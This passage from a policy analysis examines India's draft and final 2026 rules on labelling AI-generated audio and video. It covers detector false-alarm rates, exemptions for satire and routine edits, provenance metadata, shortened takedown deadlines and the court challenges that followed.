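By the time of the roundtable, China had introduced mandatory labelling rules and the EU had passed a law requiring labels on deepfakes, to be enforced from August 2026. Hindustan Times' *Deepfakes to be labelled as per new EU policy on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on the European requirement in July 2026. Foreign practice is therefore a good argument against requiring a strip 192 pixels high, but not against requiring labels at all.

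### Checking what users declare

The participants' case against heavy detection duties is stronger, because most of the videos a detector flags are genuine when fakes are rare. Suppose that 1% of a million uploaded videos are synthetic and that a detector correctly classifies 90% of both the synthetic and the genuine ones. It would flag 108,000 videos, of which only 9,000 (8.3%) would be synthetic, and it would miss another 1,000 synthetic videos.

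User declarations make the detector's flags less reliable. If users declare half of the synthetic videos, 5,000 undeclared ones remain among 995,000 videos, and only 4.3% of the detector's flags are correct.

Better detectors help, but the share of uploads that count as synthetic matters just as much. These figures are also illustrative and leave declarations aside:

| Synthetic share of a million uploads | Detector's accuracy | Videos flagged | Flagged videos that are synthetic |
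|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 108,000 | 9,000 (8.3%) |
| 1% | 99% | 19,800 | 9,900 (50%) |
| 30% | 90% | 340,000 | 270,000 (79%) |

The last row shows a problem with the narrower definition that the draft's critics wanted: the content it covers is rare, so most flags are false alarms. Most flags are correct under a definition that includes every filtered clip, because synthetic content is then common, but the labels are nearly worthless. A ministry that narrowed the definition and kept automated checks would therefore fix the problem of worthless labels but make the problem of false alarms worse.

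Krishnan answered, in Outlook Business' *AI Labelling Rules Nearing Finalisation*, that the companies concerned are large and have the technical know-how. They do, but even with the detector assumed in the second row, which is right 99% of the time, half the flags are wrong.

Under the draft, a platform that mistook real content for synthetic would label it, which is less serious than removing it. The label could still seriously harm a reporter whose genuine riot footage was marked as synthetic, and IGAP noted that the draft gave such users no way to appeal. Indian politicians already dismiss real recordings as fakes, and a mistaken label from YouTube would help them do it.

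The participants' alternative was provenance data, which largely avoids false alarms because software reads a record instead of estimating whether content is synthetic. WITNESS wanted platforms only to preserve and display that record. This would work well for people who use mainstream tools honestly, but not against forgers who attach no provenance data.

### Satire and news

The draft had no exemption for satire. An obvious parody probably fell outside it, because it doesn't appear true, but it was less clear whether realistic satire did. A comedian who cloned a minister's voice for a one-minute sketch might have to spend the first six seconds announcing that it was fake, which would spoil many jokes. In September 2026 an AI video of Kerala's chief minister, VD Satheesan, dancing drew millions of views, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026).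 Some people regard such clips as harmless jokes, while others regard them as impersonation.

A news broadcaster that blurs a witness's face or uses AI to dub an interview into Tamil has altered footage that still appears true. The draft's notice, covering a tenth of the screen, would have suggested to viewers that the report itself was doubtful.

IGAP argued that such notices might amount to compelled speech, because freedom of expression includes the right not to carry the state's message. Dhruv Garg, a founding partner of IGAP, was more cautious when he spoke to Rizwan (2025), in *Explained*. He cited *Union of India v. Motion Picture Association* (1999), under which the state may require people to carry a message that helps the public make informed decisions, but not propaganda or a distorted view. An accurate notice on a face swap should pass that test easily, but a notice that calls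 a genuine interview synthetic because software translated it probably should not, since it misinforms the public. A narrower definition would therefore remove much of the constitutional difficulty.

The draft also made deletion the safe choice for platforms. One clause let them remove prohibited content after a user's complaint without losing safe harbour, while Rule 4(1A) put them at risk if they failed to act on unlabelled SGI. Srishti Joshi of the consultancy Koan Advisory predicted in *Labelling AI content alone won’t solve misinformation. India needs smarter regulation* (ThePrint) that platforms would purge posts regardless of merit. She saw this as a retreat from *Shreya Singhal*, whose court-order standard Sachin Dhawan of The Dialogue has also defended. WITNESS suggested modest safeguards, including notice to the user, a right of appeal and published figures on removals. These would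 have cost platforms far less than automated verification.

### Labels and virality

Like Singh, IT for Change doubted that labels would solve the problem, but it concluded, contrary to the roundtable, that large platforms should do more. It argued that people who set out to deceive will not declare that their content is synthetic. It also cited research in which people judged unlabelled misinformation to be more accurate once a labelling system existed. If that also holds for deepfakes, labelling the other synthetic videos in the example above would make the 1,000 that the detector misses seem more credible.

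The group therefore asked for "circuit breakers" that slow the spread of harmful synthetic content, and for limits on how often repeat offenders can post. It also wanted audits of recommendation algorithms, and trained moderators who know the local language and context. By contrast, the Takshashila Institution asked whether India needed new rules or just better enforcement of existing ones.

All of these proposals would struggle with the recordings that the BJP posted on the eve of voting in Maharashtra. A party that wants voters to believe a fake will not declare it, so a visible label would depend on a detector catching the clip in time. A circuit breaker could have slowed the recordings during the few hours that mattered, but someone at the platform would have had to decide to hold back a post by the party that runs the national government.

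## The 2026 rules compared with the roundtable's objections

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The ministry changed its position on routine edits and label size, but not on detection or a shared standard for provenance data.

| What the roundtable wanted | Result | What the final rules contain |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer definition | Partly met | Only realistic audio and visual content that shows people or events |
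| Exemptions for routine and accessibility edits | Met | Exemptions for both, if the edit does not change the substance |
| No rigid label format | Met | A "prominent" label instead of the 10% minimum |
| Duties graded by risk | Partly met | A ban on some content and one labelling duty for the rest |
| Shared provenance standards | Refused | A metadata duty without a common standard |
| Lighter detection duties | Refused | The draft's checks, plus a duty to block unlawful content |

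No source credits The Dialogue with any of these changes. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* notes that several of the law firm's suggestions, along with those of other groups, appear to have influenced the final text. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* reports partial success for some of the group's five recommendations. Both organisations had sent comments to the ministry. The Dialogue has no traceable public statement on the February rules.

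### The new definition

Under the final rules, SGI is audio or visual content that software has made or altered so that it appears real. It must also show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". The draft did not include this second condition. The definition now excludes text, so a chatbot's essay needs no label.

The exemptions cover colour correction, noise reduction, transcription and compression, as long as the edit does not materially change or misrepresent the original. They also cover translation, accessibility features, and documents and training materials made in good faith. MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, adds blurring faces and number plates. A broadcaster can therefore blur a witness's face without labelling the report as synthetic.

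Dubbing is harder to classify. The ministry lists translation as exempt but gives voice cloning as an example of SGI, so an interview that software dubs into Tamil in the speaker's own cloned voice could be exempt or count as SGI. Nishith Desai Associates also consider satire and re-enactments a grey area, because people differ on what looks real. The definition is much better than the draft's, but platforms still have to judge what looks real.

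### Two videos under the draft and the final rules

Suppose a creator films herself reviewing a phone, then uses AI to add captions and remove traffic noise. Under the October draft, her video would probably have counted as SGI, so the AI tool's maker would have had to mark it, and the platform would have added its own label once she declared the edits.

She can now honestly declare that the video is not SGI. But a large platform must still check her declaration before publishing, and its detector might misclassify the cleaned-up audio as a synthetic voice. As WITNESS points out, the rules provide no specific way to challenge a wrong label. She could use the general complaints procedure, but the platform would have seven days to respond.

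The exemption depends on both the tool and what the edit does. If a noise filter removed the booing from a recording of a political rally, the edit would misrepresent the event and the exemption would not apply.

A fraudster might clone a well-known banker's voice, put it over genuine interview footage and promote a fake investment. The draft's new provisions would have treated this video much like the phone review, requiring a declaration, a check and a label. Older rules on impersonation and misinformation already prohibited the video, but the draft did not put such fakes in a separate category.

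The final rules prohibit synthetically generated information that deceptively misrepresents a real person's identity, voice or statements, so labelling such content would not make it acceptable. Platforms must use technical measures to stop people from making or sharing it. Once they know about it, they must act, for example by removing the content or suspending the user's account. They may also have to disclose the user's identity to the victim where the law provides for that.

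The platform has two hours to remove the video if the banker complains and three if it receives a court order or government notice, but it may have 36 hours if a viewer reports the scam. Until somebody complains, removal depends largely on the platform's detector, and The Dialogue's report had criticised such tools for working poorly in Indian languages. The final rules are still a clear improvement on the draft because they exempt the first video and prohibit the second.

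### How far the rules grade risk

The prohibited category also includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, forged documents, and content that helps people obtain explosives or weapons. The rules grade risk only coarsely, because all other SGI needs a prominent label, whatever its subject. A realistic AI-generated shopper in a furniture advertisement is treated the same as an AI-generated patient in a lawful advertisement for a clinic. Tuheena Raj, the creator at the roundtable, had wanted strong labels mainly on subjects such as health, finance and politics.

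The rules also do little to match duties to a company's role. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026) that they do not distinguish between infrastructure providers, model developers and user-facing platforms. The draft required services that help people create or alter SGI to mark content. The final version extends this duty to services that help people share SGI, which Nishith Desai Associates think could include messaging and cloud storage.

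For small creators and advertising agencies, the main new risk may come from the platforms. The law firm expects platforms to write the duty to declare SGI into their terms of use, so a user who makes a false declaration could lose the post or the account. This is less severe than the "liability dumping" that advertisers feared, but an agency that misjudges what counts as SGI could still lose access to its audience.

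### Provenance data and detection

The roundtable's participants wanted "interoperable provenance standards rather than heavy detection obligations", according to The Tribune. The 2026 rules require services, where technically feasible, to embed permanent metadata or another provenance marker in SGI, including a unique identifier, and services must not let users remove it. But the rules do not require a common format, so one platform may be unable to read another's marker.

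WITNESS makes the more basic criticism that the identifier points to the service whose system made or altered the file, but need not record what the AI did. A journalist who uses AI to translate an interview could get much the same marker as one who uses it to invent a quotation. The rules do not require a cryptographic signature, so a platform may not notice if someone has changed the data. They also do not prevent the government from making a company link an identifier to a user's account.

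California's law requires provenance data to follow a widely adopted industry specification without naming a particular technology. MeitY could have done the same, and it missed an opportunity by not doing so. This omission is the most relevant to The Dialogue's published work, because its report had called for standardised watermarks.

The 2026 rules go further than the draft on detection. Large platforms must still verify what users declare, and any service that helps people make or share SGI must now use technical measures to block unlawful SGI. WITNESS reads this as a duty to screen for violations of any Indian law before publication. Errors are now more serious, because a false alarm that usually led to a wrong label under the draft can now stop a lawful video from being published.

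False alarms would also make up a larger share of the uploads flagged, because unlawful fakes are rarer than synthetic content in general. If one upload in 1,000 is an unlawful fake and a filter is right 99% of the time, about 91% of the uploads it blocks would be blocked by mistake. A platform could make the filter less sensitive, but it would then miss more unlawful fakes.

The rules soften the duty to verify declarations a little, asking large platforms only for "reasonable and proportionate" measures. They keep the draft's provision that platforms can lose safe harbour if they "knowingly" allow SGI that breaks the rules. Nishith Desai Associates note that the rules do not explain what counts as knowledge, or whether a platform could lose safe harbour for an honest failure to detect a fake. The firm expects cautious platforms to label too much, which would lead users to ignore the labels.

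### Deadlines that were not in the draft

The most controversial change, the new deadlines, was not in the October draft, so the roundtable's guests had no chance to discuss it. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a summary on a government-backed information portal, lists the deadlines.

| What reaches the platform | Old deadline | New deadline |
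|---|---|---|
| Court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint from the person shown about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or a morphed image | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Most other complaints seeking removal of content that Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other grievance | 15 days | 7 days |

These limits apply to all content, including posts unrelated to AI. CCIA objected that companies had only ten days to prepare for duties on which the ministry had not consulted, and asked the ministry to pause the rules and consult again. The association has a commercial interest, but WITNESS made the same complaint about consultation. In a small sign of haste, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published six days after the rules took effect, fixed two references that cited the code of criminal procedure without the penal code.

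The free speech objection is that three hours leaves little time to judge context. In the ministry's example, a platform that receives a notice at 11 am must remove the content by 2 pm. By then, someone may need to work out whether a clip in Bhojpuri is a forgery or a joke, and whether the notice is lawful. Supreme Court Observer argues that platforms will remove content first and review it later, particularly satire or political commentary. It adds that the short window arguably inverts the *Shreya Singhal* standard.

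The incentives support this prediction. A platform that leaves a post up risks losing safe harbour, while the rules confirm that removing content to comply with them does not endanger that protection. WITNESS also warns that people could get genuine footage removed by claiming it is synthetic. The same three-hour limit applies to notices about child abuse and defamation, and the rules give uploaders no specific right to be notified or to appeal.

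Officials argued that once a post had gone viral, harm spread too quickly for the old rules' 36-hour limit, according to Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, described the rules in a newspaper article as a move from "reactive moderation to ex ante governance", meaning that platforms should act before harm occurs.

This answer is strong for intimate images, where every extra view hurts an identifiable person, and WITNESS accepts the need for speed there. It is also plausible for a fake released just before an election. It is much weaker for defamation and political criticism, where the facts may be disputed and the person demanding removal may hold office. The deadline also does not shorten the time a victim spends obtaining an order.

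The two-hour limit may threaten satire more than the three-hour limit, which has drawn more attention. Like the 24-hour limit it replaced, the two-hour limit covers impersonation, so a platform now has less time to assess a politician's complaint about a realistic parody than it would have for a court order. Sachin Dhawan of The Dialogue had argued that private complaints should never put safe harbour at risk.

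A better rule would keep the two-hour limit for intimate images and allow more time for other impersonation complaints, with notice to the uploader and a quick appeal.

### Later proposals, court challenges and enforcement

MeitY proposed further amendments on 30 March 2026 and added a labelling proposal on 21 April. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) also criticised an October 2025 change that formalised Sahyog, a government portal through which many central and state agencies send takedown notices. The organisation saw little transparency and few safeguards in it. Sahyog matters more now because its notices carry a three-hour deadline.

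The main court challenges concern these notices rather than AI labels. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani filed petitions in the Bombay High Court. X appealed in Karnataka against its 2025 defeat, and the Digipub Foundation is appealing against the Karnataka court's refusal to let it join X's lawsuit. On 22 July the Supreme Court put all four cases on hold while it considered the government's request to move them to the Supreme Court, according to The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*.

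The government argued that the high courts had read *Shreya Singhal* in contradictory ways. The Karnataka court upheld the rule on takedown notices, while the Bombay court struck down a rule that let a government unit identify false information about the central government. The Tech Trace points out that the two rulings dealt with different provisions, one on how platforms must remove content and the other on what users may not post. The conflict is therefore less direct than the government suggested, though a single ruling would still be useful for rules that apply nationwide.

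The Supreme Court paused the cases but left the rules in force, so platforms must still meet the deadlines. On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned its two petitions without setting a new date (Benwal 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). The delay favours the government because platforms will have built their systems around the rules before any court decides whether the rules are valid.

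Deepfakes have also become a reason to bring platforms into the wider takedown system. In August, in a public-interest case about deepfakes, X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify an order to join Sahyog, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

Evidence of enforcement is thin and mostly concerns removal. Deccan Chronicle's *Bombay HC Directs X, Meta, Google To Take Down Defamatory AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that in August the Bombay High Court told the three companies to take down defamatory AI deepfakes of Nitin Gadkari, the road transport minister. The case shows that a senior politician can get a court order, but not whether an ordinary victim can get a video removed in two hours.

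The same month, Singh reported in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* that platforms were increasingly restricting posts by journalists, activists and political parties after government demands. This fits the free speech objection, but it doesn't show how many of those posts were lawful or whether the shorter deadline caused the increase. Finding out would require published figures on notices, removals and successful appeals. WITNESS had asked the ministry to make publishing these figures mandatory, but the final rules don't.
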